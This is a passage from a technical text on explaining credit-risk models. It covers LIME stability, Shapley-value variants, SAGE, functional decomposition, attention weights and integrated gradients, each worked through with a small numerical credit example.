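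The variables stability index is the share of selected variables that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If two runs each select seven variables and have five in common, they score 5/7, or 71%. The coefficients stability index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap between two runs. This test is lenient because noisy coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily.

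Visani and colleagues tested LIME on 56,311 loans from several Italian financial institutions, 3% of which had gone bad. They trained boosted trees on 20 variables and ran LIME ten times on a customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. With a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, the explanations were consistent, and the main reasons were the customer's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the previous year. When these settings were poorly chosen, each run produced a different explanation, which an analyst who ran LIME only once would not have noticed.

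They used only 20 variables partly because LIME had failed on a model with 100, giving nearly all of them similar, low importance. In data with many variables, almost all cases are about equally far from the applicant, so the weights no longer distinguish nearby cases from distant ones. This is a serious limitation for lenders, whose models may use hundreds of variables. Selecting K variables does not solve it because LIME calculates the weights before it selects the variables.

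Researchers have tried several ways to make LIME more stable. DLIME uses real cases from the training data instead of random samples, but Visani and colleagues note that it may approximate the model badly where there are few such cases. *ABLE* (2025) lists other variants that improve the sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME.

Stability alone is a poor goal, however. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that simple surrogates are often almost perfectly stable because they are inflexible. The paper's more flexible surrogate was slightly less stable but reproduced the model more closely on most datasets. In the credit model, the unlimited-width fit is perfectly stable because it gives every applicant 14 points for debt and 15 for a missed payment, but those values are wrong for the refused applicant.

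### When few borrowers default

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied how explanations are affected when few borrowers default, as is the case for most lenders. They used data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 to create datasets with progressively fewer defaulters. LIME and SHAP explanations both became less stable as defaults became rarer. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

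Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this work to four public datasets and more types of model. They resampled the training data to eight default rates between 1% and 30%. At each rate they trained every type of model 25 times on different samples and explained its predictions for the same 300 customers. Explanations varied most at default rates of 1% and 3%.

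They also tested cost-sensitive models, which weight each error by the amount the lender would lose on the loan. Compared with assigning everyone the average default rate, the best of these models cut expected costs by 55%, while ordinary boosted trees cut them by 29%. But the importance values for the cost-sensitive models varied more at every default rate, so a lender may have to choose between lower losses and more consistent reasons.

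Ballegeer and colleagues kept the number of loans in each training set constant, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaulters. The instability they found may therefore come from the small number of defaulters rather than the low rate itself. In the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 loans, a 1% default rate left about seven defaulters in the training set. A bank with a million loans and the same default rate would have 10,000 defaulters, and its explanations might be much more stable.

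The test also retrained the model each time, whereas Visani and colleagues kept it fixed, so some of the variation must come from the models. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out that most tests cannot show whether the explanation method or the model caused a poor result. In the credit model, a missed payment rightly counts for more when debt is high, but a test that required similar applicants to get similar explanations would penalise this difference. Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on interpretable models, where the right answer is known, but acknowledges that this also has limits.

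A lender can separate the two sources of variation by running the explainer several times on each retrained model. Differences between runs on one model come from the explainer, and any further differences between models come from retraining. The distinction hardly matters to the applicant, because either way the reasons given for refusal depend partly on chance.

Rebalancing the training data does not reliably make explanations more stable. On the largest dataset, explanations became less stable when Ballegeer and colleagues raised the share of borrowers who had defaulted from 6.7% to 25% or more. They mention two newer methods, S-LIME and RankSHAP, that use statistical tests to make explanations more stable.

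LIME can explain any model, but its explanations are more consistent for some models than for others. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) applied a stability index to LIME explanations on a German credit dataset. The explanations scored 0.79 for random forests and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted tree model. Outside finance, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found that LIME's stability depended strongly on the type of model.

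Studies disagree on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. LIME's importance values generally varied less than SHAP's in the tests by Ballegeer and colleagues, but LIME scored lower in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*. The two studies used different tests and measures, so neither supports a general ranking.

### When the lender changes its model

In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), mostly researchers at J.P. Morgan, distinguish between robustness to small changes in the input, to changes in the lender's model, and to changes in the explainer's settings. Work they review found LIME and SHAP considerably less robust to small input changes than gradient-based methods. Explanations based on unrealistic samples can also be made misleading.

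Model changes are a particular problem for counterfactuals, because applicants need time to act on the explanation. Suppose the refused applicant spends a year reducing their debt and reapplies with a predicted risk of 10%. If the lender has meanwhile lowered its limit to 9%, it will refuse them again, even though they did what the explanation described. Searching for the smallest sufficient change makes this more likely, because it tends to leave the applicant only just inside the limit.

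Mishra and colleagues describe methods for finding counterfactuals that are more likely to remain valid when the model changes. One of them, ROAR, repeatedly finds the model change, within set bounds, that would most damage the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. Counterfactuals that resemble real applicants are also more likely to remain valid if the lender only retrains the model on the same data.

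This protection usually requires a larger change from the applicant. In the credit model, a low debt ratio and no missed payment would reduce the risk to 5%, which would still pass if the lender halved its limit. But the applicant would have to wait for the missed payment to drop out of the record, even though reducing debt is enough under the current rules. The lender could instead promise to honour the original counterfactual for a fixed period, even if it replaces the model.

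## Shapley values, from 2017

Shapley values divide a prediction into shares that add up to it. LIME's coefficients don't, because each one can include the whole effect of an interaction between variables. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint profit among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. To explain a model, analysts treat the input variables as the players and the prediction as the profit.

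Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Three earlier methods had already used Shapley's formula to explain models. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and several methods for neural networks produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per variable. Within this form, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

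- Local accuracy: the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a variable that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number does not fall.

LIME satisfies missingness, but its usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

### Dividing the refused applicant's risk

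Let S be a set of variables whose values the analyst knows. The value of the set, v(S), is the average prediction when those variables keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the reference group. With p variables, the Shapley value of variable j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain j

To calculate the Shapley value of variable j, the analyst reveals the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the average prediction changes when variable j is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. The credit model has two variables, so there are only two orders. With all applicants as the reference group, both orders start from the average risk of 13%.

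| Order | Risk after one value | Risk after both | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 20% | 40% | 7 | 20 |
| Missed payment first | 25% | 40% | 15 | 12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | | | **11** | **16** |

The two Shapley values add up to 27 points, the gap between 40% and 13%. Whichever variable comes second gets more, because the interaction takes full effect only once both variables are known. Averaging over the orders splits the interaction equally between them.

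*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of such methods, points out that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds only for a fixed v, and that the choice of v also matters. Choosing v includes choosing the reference group.

| Reference group | Average risk | Gap to explain | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 27 | 11 | 16 |
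| Approved applicants | 6% | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Refused applicants | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All applicants at the new branch, where one in ten has high debt | 7.4% | 32.6 | 19.8 | 12.8 |

The missed payment is the main reason in two rows and the debt ratio in the other two, although the model and the applicant are the same. Each row is a local explanation that depends on the choice of reference group. If a lender opened the new branch and kept "all applicants" as its reference group, it would start sending applicants different reasons from those it had sent to identical applicants before.

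For a letter about a refusal, the comparison with approved applicants is the most useful of the four. It puts debt first, as the counterfactual and the anchor did. The missed payment still receives 12 points because this comparison explains the risk. If the analyst instead applies the formula to the decision, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, debt receives the entire attribution and the missed payment receives 0.

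Shapley values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Boosted tree classifiers add up log odds rather than probabilities, so analysts often compute Shapley values for them in log odds. On that scale, with all applicants as the reference group, the refused applicant's values are 0.78 for debt and 0.95 for the missed payment. The missed payment's share of the total falls from 59% to 55%. It still has the larger value in this example, but a lender should not describe log-odds values to an applicant as percentage points of risk.

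### A variable that the model does not use

Suppose the lender buys a second credit report, which adds a column N to each file. N records the same missed payments as M, so the two are always equal, but the risk formula does not use N. Whether N gets a nonzero Shapley value depends on how the analyst fills in the unknown values.

Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown values from the reference group without regard to the known ones. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw them only from people who share the applicant's known values. The two are equal when the variables are independent, as debt and missed payments are in the credit model, but they differ for N.

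| | Debt ratio | Missed payment (M) | Second report (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Conditional | 12.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Under the conditional approach, learning that N is 1 reveals that M is 1, so the average risk rises as much as it would for M. Whichever of the two comes first in an order gets all the credit, so they end up with equal shares. Debt's share rises from 11 to 12.3, making it the leading reason, because debt now comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders, whereas it came after M alone in half. A lender that used conditional values could therefore change the main reason it gives by adding a column to the file, without changing the model.

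*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an unresolved debate over whether to credit a variable that cannot affect the output. Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical, while other researchers want explanations to reveal the variable's indirect influence.

Interventional values have the opposite weakness. If a developer replaces M with N in the risk formula, every real applicant's score stays the same, but the interventional values switch to 16 for N and 0 for M. They depend on the formula's prediction for someone with M = 1 and N = 0, and no such person exists. The conditional values stay at 7.3 each, since they use predictions only for combinations that occur.

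Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue for interventional values when an explanation should be true to the model and conditional values when it should be true to the data. To illustrate the first case, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's variables once by each kind of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten variables with their averages, in order of rank, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

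This result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, a variable's interventional value is its scorecard contribution relative to the average applicant, which equals the fall in log odds when the variable moves to its average. The experiment is better read as demonstrating what interventional values mean. It also does not show what applicants can do, since they cannot change their age to the average.

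Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they can be nonzero even for genes the regression dropped. But another regression method, which spreads its coefficients over correlated variables, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

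A lender might use conditional values to look for proxies. If it leaves sex out of the model but includes it in the explanation, a large conditional value for sex would suggest that other variables carry the same information. Chen and colleagues mention this use but note that correlation analysis can also find proxies. When a lender gives applicants reasons for its decision, interventional values are safer, because it should not tell someone that a variable counted against them when the model never used it.

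The distinction also affects what readers can conclude from a credit study. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, trained neural networks on 4,172 loans to small agricultural businesses. The inputs were ordinary credit data, loan officers' written assessments and four climate risks over the twelve months before each loan. SHAP ranked waterlogging by rain as the most influential climate risk. This ranking is evidence about the networks' predictions, but it cannot show whether waterlogging causes default because it does not separate waterlogging from other conditions that accompany heavy rain.

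### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With 33 variables, the formula requires v for 8.6 billion sets, so analysts need a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which works for any model:

1. It picks many sets of variables.
2. For each set S, it keeps the applicant's values for the variables in S, takes the rest from the reference group and averages the model's predictions. This gives an estimate of v(S).
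3. It fits a linear regression in which v(S) is the outcome and the inputs record whether each variable is in S. The coefficients are the Shapley values.

The regression weights each set by

π(S) = (p − 1) / [(number of sets of the same size) × |S| × (p − |S|)]

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the reference average and the applicant's prediction exactly. For the credit model, that fixes the total at 27 points. Debt alone adds 7 and the missed payment alone adds 12. The regression splits the remaining 8 equally, which again gives 11 for debt and 16 for the missed payment.

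KernelSHAP is therefore a version of LIME with a different weighting. It gives the most weight to sets with very few or very many variables, whereas LIME favours cases close to the applicant. With ten variables, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. The analyst no longer has to choose a kernel width, but must choose a reference group.

KernelSHAP is slow. If it tries 2,000 sets and fills in each one from 100 reference applicants, it needs 200,000 predictions to explain one person. The results also vary slightly with the sets it samples. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a fast exact method for trees, now known as TreeSHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a model-agnostic method would have needed almost two days of processor time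 to explain a kidney disease dataset of 10,745 patient visits, and over three years to measure interactions as well.

TreeSHAP has two versions that compute different quantities. The interventional version takes a set of reference applicants and uses the tree's splits to compute the interventional values exactly for that set. The path-dependent version uses no reference applicants. It follows the applicant down the tree, and at a split on a variable outside S, it takes both branches and weights them by the shares of training cases that went each way.

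Filom and colleagues (2023), who worked at the lender Discover, showed in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the path-dependent version can give different attributions for two trees that make identical predictions. In their example, the top variable differed in at least 27% of cases, although a training algorithm would have been almost equally likely to produce either tree.

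The credit model shows how this happens if debt and missed payments are related. Suppose again that 36% of applicants with high debt have missed a payment, compared with only 4% of those with low debt. The average risk becomes 14.6%, which leaves 25.4 percentage points to explain for the refused applicant.

| Method | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Conditional | 6.2 | 19.2 |
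| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on missed payments first | 4.2 | 21.2 |

In the tree that splits on debt first, if the analyst knows only that debt is high, the algorithm follows the high-debt branch, where 36% have missed a payment, and gets the conditional average of 24%. If the analyst knows only about the missed payment, the algorithm averages both debt branches with equal weight and gets the interventional average of 25%. The path-dependent method therefore mixes the two approaches in a way that depends on the order of the splits.

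The quantity can be classified separately from the algorithm that computes it. Interventional Shapley values are model-agnostic because they depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. TreeSHAP's interventional version computes them with a model-specific algorithm, but KernelSHAP would return the same numbers given enough samples and the same reference group.

Path-dependent values are model-specific in a stronger sense. Two trees with the same outputs can have different values, so no method that only queries a model could reproduce them. Readers can't tell which kind a report contains if the values are labeled only "SHAP values". A validator should ask which version and reference data were used, especially if a lender compares explanations before and after retraining.

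KernelSHAP can also cause confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, which are hard to estimate, and then simplified the calculation by assuming that the variables are independent. The usual calculation therefore produces interventional values instead of the conditional ones defined in their paper.

### Averaging local values

Analysts often rank variables by their average absolute Shapley value across many people. The calculation is short for the credit model with independent variables and all applicants as the reference group.

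| Debt ratio | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Value for debt | Value for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.4 | −6 | −2 |
| Low | Yes | 0.1 | −11 | +8 |
| High | No | 0.4 | +6 | −4 |
| High | Yes | 0.1 | +11 | +16 |
| **Average absolute value** | | | **7.0** | **4.8** |

Debt ranks first globally, but the missed payment ranks first for the refused applicant under the same reference group. Most people have not missed a payment, and M has a small effect for them. A lender that chose reasons for individual refusals from its global ranking would give this applicant the reasons in the wrong order.

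The average absolute Shapley value shows the typical size of each variable's effect but not its direction. Plain averages would not show direction either, because the positive and negative values here cancel to exactly zero for both variables. The average absolute values also hide the interaction. The global LIME surrogate from the previous section, 3 + 14D + 15M, has no interaction, yet its average absolute Shapley values are also 7.0 and 4.8. This ranking therefore cannot distinguish the two models, even though the surrogate puts the refused applicant's risk at 32% instead of 40%.

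*Explainable AI for Trees* recommends plotting a dot for every person instead of a single bar for each variable. In a model of mortality risk, these plots showed that many medical measurements had low average importance but a very large effect on a few people. The four rows above serve the same purpose for the credit model.

Rankings of variables by average SHAP value can be very stable over time. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained boosted trees with 18 variables on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016, part of a dataset of 1,345,310 loans. The SHAP rankings for loans made in 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996, even though the default rate fell from 23% to 16%. The model was the same in both years, so the result shows that the change in borrowers hardly affected the ranking. It does not show whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining, or whether the explanations for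 individual borrowers were stable.

### A Shapley value for the whole model

A global result can also be obtained without averaging. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply Shapley's formula to the model's accuracy over the whole population. In their method, SAGE, v(S) is the reduction in the model's error from using the variables in S, compared with giving everyone the average prediction.

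If the credit model is correct, predicting 13% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,131, and the full model reduces it to 1,030. Debt alone reduces the error by 49, missed payments alone by 36, and both together by 101. SAGE averages the reduction from adding each feature first and adding it second, which gives (49 + 65)/2 = 57 for debt and (36 + 52)/2 = 44 for missed payments. These add up to the full reduction of 101. The permutation importances for the same model, 130 and 104, add up to 234, more than twice that reduction.

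SAGE can also detect a variable that makes predictions worse. In the earlier payment holiday example, missed payments stop predicting default, and their permutation importance falls to 0. Their average absolute Shapley value remains 4.8 because the model's outputs have not changed, but their SAGE value becomes −44, and the SAGE value of debt falls to 41. The total is −3, so the old model now predicts slightly worse than if it gave everyone a 13% probability of default.

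Covert and colleagues tested whether adding up the importances of a set of variables gives a good estimate of how well those variables predict. They retrained models on thousands of sets and compared each model's error with the total importance of its variables. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.957 for both SAGE and permutation importance, so SAGE's extra calculation made no difference there. The correlation was only 0.262 when importance was measured by removing one variable at a time and retraining, as one would expect if the variables overlap.

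SAGE is still linked to local explanations, because it equals the average of Shapley values computed for each person's prediction error instead of the prediction. Calculating it by averaging these individual values took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as estimating it directly. Like permutation importance, SAGE requires actual outcomes.

### One decomposition for local and global results

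Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, split a model into a constant, a curve for each variable and a separate term for each interaction. For the refused applicant, the parts are

40 = 13 (average) + 7 (high debt) + 12 (missed payment) + 8 (both together)

The interventional Shapley value of a variable is its own part plus an equal share of each interaction it belongs to. The value is 7 + 4 = 11 for debt and 12 + 4 = 16 for the missed payment. Adding a variable's own part to the average gives its partial dependence. For high debt, this is 13 + 7 = 20%, the same figure as on the response curve.

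The 12 points for a missed payment are global, the same for everyone who has missed one. The Shapley value is local because it also includes a share of the interaction, which depends on the person's debt. For someone with low debt, the interaction is −8 and half of it goes to the missed payment, which gets 12 − 4 = 8 points. An analyst who reports all the parts separately both describes the model completely and explains every individual prediction.

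A Shapley value can mislead because it combines a variable's own effect with its share of interactions. Hiabu and colleagues give an example in which a variable's own effect is +0.4 and its share of an interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero, as if the model had not used it. Reporting interactions separately avoids this and recovers the information about them that the average absolute values lost. In the credit model, the average sizes of the parts are 7.0 for debt, 4.8 for missed payments and 3.2 for the interaction, whereas the interaction would be 0 in the additive surrogate.

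The drawback is that an exact decomposition can have too many terms. Fifty variables have 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, so the method is practical only if the developer limits how many variables can interact, for example by keeping every tree shallow. Even then, few people would read more than the largest terms.

### Grouping people by their explanations

Analysts can form cohorts from local explanations, instead of defining them in advance. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed Global Attribution Mapping, which clusters people whose explanations are similar:

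1. It takes a local attribution for each person, drops the signs and rescales the numbers to add up to 100%.
2. It measures how much two people's rankings of the variables differ, with more weight on the important variables.
3. It sorts people into K groups and uses the most central person's attribution to describe each group.

They used LIME and two methods for neural networks, but Shapley values would work too. With two groups, the credit model's population would split into people like the refused applicant, for whom the missed payment ranks first, and the other 90%, for whom debt ranks first. This split shows that the global ranking does not fit everybody. But the method ignores signs, so the larger group includes both people whose high debt led to a refusal and people whose low debt led to an approval. A lender would need to separate them before using the groups to describe its decisions.

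Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on home equity credit applications from FICO. They trained a neural network on seven useful variables and three columns of random noise, hid the variable names and asked 55 online workers to remove the three least important variables. The workers chose the noise in 94% of cases. This mainly shows that the attributions ranked noise last and that the workers could read the bar chart. In a second study, 55 credit modelling practitioners compared the method with Ribeiro and colleagues' method for selecting representative LIME explanations. Preferences split almost evenly among the two methods and "no preference".

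Two well-known financial studies grouped explanations based on Shapley values. In the Bank of England paper *Machine Learning Explainability in Finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) explained a model of mortgage default with Quantitative Input Influence, one of the earlier Shapley methods, which only queries the model. The main drivers included the size of the loan relative to the value of the home and the current interest rate, in line with earlier economic research. Because the explanations varied considerably between groups of loans, the researchers clustered them instead of relying on one ranking for the whole portfolio.

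Bussmann, Giudici and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Credit Risk Management*, studied credit risk in peer-to-peer lending using data on 15,000 small and medium-sized companies. They built a network that linked companies with similar Shapley values. Both risky and safe borrowers formed groups with similar financial characteristics. A credit analyst could use these groups to find known borrowers that the model scored for reasons similar to a new applicant's, even if their accounts look different. Clustering will produce groups from almost any data, though, so a lender should check that the same groups appear in a new sample of borrowers.

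Local Shapley values can also support a global test of discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a second model to predict a protected characteristic, such as sex, from people's Shapley values alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. A lender who looked only at outcomes could miss this if one variable favoured women and another favoured men by the same amount. The test is strict because it also detects indirect differences. If a model uses income, and men and women have different incomes, their Shapley values for income will differ even though the model applies the same formula to everyone.

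## Attention, gradients and language models, from 2017

LIME, KernelSHAP and some counterfactual searches can explain a model from its outputs alone. An analyst with access to a neural network can also read some of the intermediate numbers it calculates as an explanation, most commonly attention weights and gradients. Attention became much more important after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers have since used these models to read financial text, predict default and write explanations of other models.

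### How attention combines its inputs

Suppose a network predicts a borrower's risk from three months of account data. For each month it calculates a value, which carries information about the month, and a score, which determines how much the month counts. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of month i = exp(scoreᵢ) / [exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + exp(score₃)]

The output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. A transformer gets each score by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. For all parts of the input at once, the calculation is

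Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the conversion from scores to weights shown above.

| Month | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.489 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **0.601** |

The first month has the largest weight, but the second contributes 81% of the output. An analyst who plotted only the weights would identify the wrong month as the most influential. In a real network, the values are long lists of numbers and later layers process the result further, so even the last column would be an incomplete explanation.

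Attention weights are model-specific, since only networks with an attention layer have them. They are also local, because the network calculates new weights for every input.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes a network that forecasts several steps ahead and has two sets of weights that people can inspect. At each time step, a variable-selection layer gives every input variable a weight and combines the variables in those proportions. A later attention layer weights the time steps.

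Transformers usually run several attention calculations side by side, each with its own values. The paper points out that the weights alone would then not indicate importance, so its network uses the same values in every calculation and averages the weights. The problem in the three-month example remains, because the values for different days can still differ in size. The network also mixes information from neighbouring days before applying attention, and a shortcut lets information bypass the attention layer. The weight on a particular Tuesday is therefore only a rough guide to the influence of that day's data.

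One experiment forecast the volatility of 31 stock indices (41 according to one of the paper's tables) over the next five trading days, using data from the previous 252. The researchers collected the variable-selection weights for the whole test set and reported their spread.

| Variable | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past volatility | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.714 |
| Past daily returns | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
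| Day of the month being forecast | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| Month being forecast | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.713 |
| Region of the index | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Past volatility gets about the same weight in most forecasts, so its median weight is a fair global summary. The weight on the day of the month ranges from 7% to 91%, and its median describes few individual forecasts. The region gets a weight of 1 whether or not the network uses it, because it is the only fixed characteristic and the network weights those separately from the other variables.

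The attention weights over time raise the same problem. On average, the network gave equal weight to every day of the past year, much like a moving average. To find out when it departed from this pattern, the researchers measured the distance between the average weights p and the weights q on a given date:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The weights in the three-month example are 0.27 from equal weights, just below the 0.3 that the researchers used to mark an unusual period. For the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2015, the largest distances came at times of high volatility, such as the 2008 crisis, when the network's weights were concentrated on sharp changes in trend. The training data included these years, so the result does not show that the network would behave the same way in a new crisis.

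The researchers also made the variable-selection weights the same for every input. This raised the error on 90th-percentile forecasts by about 4% on average across the paper's four datasets. Varying the weights by input therefore helped the network predict, and a single averaged ranking of the variables leaves out that variation.

Averaging is nevertheless common. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024) describes adding up attention weights by variable or by time period to get an overall importance. It classes attention networks as interpretable models because the weights come from the model itself. By the definition used here, these networks are not inherently interpretable, since nobody can work out a prediction by reading the weights. One network in the survey predicted the Nasdaq 100 index from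 its members' shares and ranked NetApp, Fox and Tripadvisor as the most important, though none was among the largest companies in the index. Share prices tend to move together, so another network might have predicted equally well with most of its weight on other companies.

### Whether attention explains

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction if other weights would work equally well. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights of text classifiers were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found that replacing the attention weights in trained networks with very different ones often gave almost the same predictions. In the three-month example, weights of 0, 0.07 and 0.93 also give an output of about 0.60, but the largest weight is on the third month instead of the first.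 Jain and Wallace concluded that people should not treat standard attention weights as explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to replacing the weights. A network calculates its attention weights from the input with parameters that it learned together with all the others, so finding weights of 0, 0.07 and 0.93 by hand does not show that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several.

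They then proposed tests of their own. In one, they forced the network to use equal attention weights and checked whether its predictions got worse. In another, they gave the trained weights to a much simpler model, which looks at each word separately, to see whether the weights helped it. They repeated this test with "adversarial" weights, taken from networks they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

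| Data | Network, trained weights | Network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, trained weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

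The trained weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversarial weights were usually much less useful, but they worked just as well on the anaemia data, so Jain and Wallace's objection holds for that dataset. On a task that separated business news from world news, the network scored 0.964 with trained weights and 0.960 with equal ones, so its attention weights could hardly explain its predictions. A bank could run the equal-weights test on its own network before showing anyone a chart of its attention weights.

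The firm conclusions in both papers come from small networks with a single attention layer. The argument is harder to settle for large language models, which have many attention layers.

### Newer tests of attention

Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, tested attention on financial text. Their network sorts US companies into four risk groups from the section of the annual report in which managers discuss results. They combined its attention weights into word clouds covering all the reports for a year, another global display built from local weights. To test the weights, they removed the words and sentences with the highest weights and measured how the network's predictions changed. If performance falls, the network must have used what was removed. Removing high-weight words must also lower performance more than removing the same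 number of other words to show that the weights rank words correctly.

*CVTA* (2026) ran a related test on medical data, setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The squared error rose by 0.0417, which the paper takes as evidence that the weights are faithful. But rescaling can mislead, as the three-month example shows. Removing the first month this way raises the output from 0.60 to 1.60, while removing the second lowers it only to 0.15. The first month appears to matter more, although it contributed just 0.067. Most of the rise comes from the second month, whose weight triples when the first is removed.

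Researchers also use attention to explain errors. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examines why FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a negative label to a sentence saying that losses dropped by 16%. According to the paper, attention concentrates on the figure and the verb "dropped", so the model fails to connect the verb with "losses".

That explanation may be right, but the same attention pattern could also occur when the model is correct. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found this in a language model told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. A fair test of the FinBERT explanation would compare the sentence with "profits dropped by 16%", which is bad news. If attention on "dropped" is just as high there, attention alone cannot account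 for the error.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can miss an effect that has levelled off. Suppose a risk score rises from 0 to 1 as a borrower's debts go from 0 to €10,000, then stays at 1. For someone with debts of €20,000, the gradient is zero, even though those debts raised the score from 0 to 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline case r to the applicant x:

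attribution of variable j = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ at the point r + α(x − r) dα, for α from 0 to 1

The result is called integrated gradients. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the two predictions. In practice, software calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line from r to x and averages them.

For the refused applicant in the small credit model, treat D and M as continuous and start from an applicant with D = M = 0, whose risk is 5%. Both variables equal α along the line. The gradient is 10 + 20M for the debt ratio and 5 + 20D for the missed payment, so the attributions are

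debt ratio: ∫ (10 + 20α) dα = 20

missed payment: ∫ (5 + 20α) dα = 15

The gradient-based attributions are 20 points for high debt and 15 for the missed payment, which add up to 35, the gap between 40% and 5%. Shapley values with the same baseline are also 20 and 15. Adding high debt first raises the risk by 10 points and adding it second raises it by 30, which averages 20. For the missed payment, the figures are 5 and 25, which average 15. A method that uses gradients and one that only queries the model can therefore give identical explanations.

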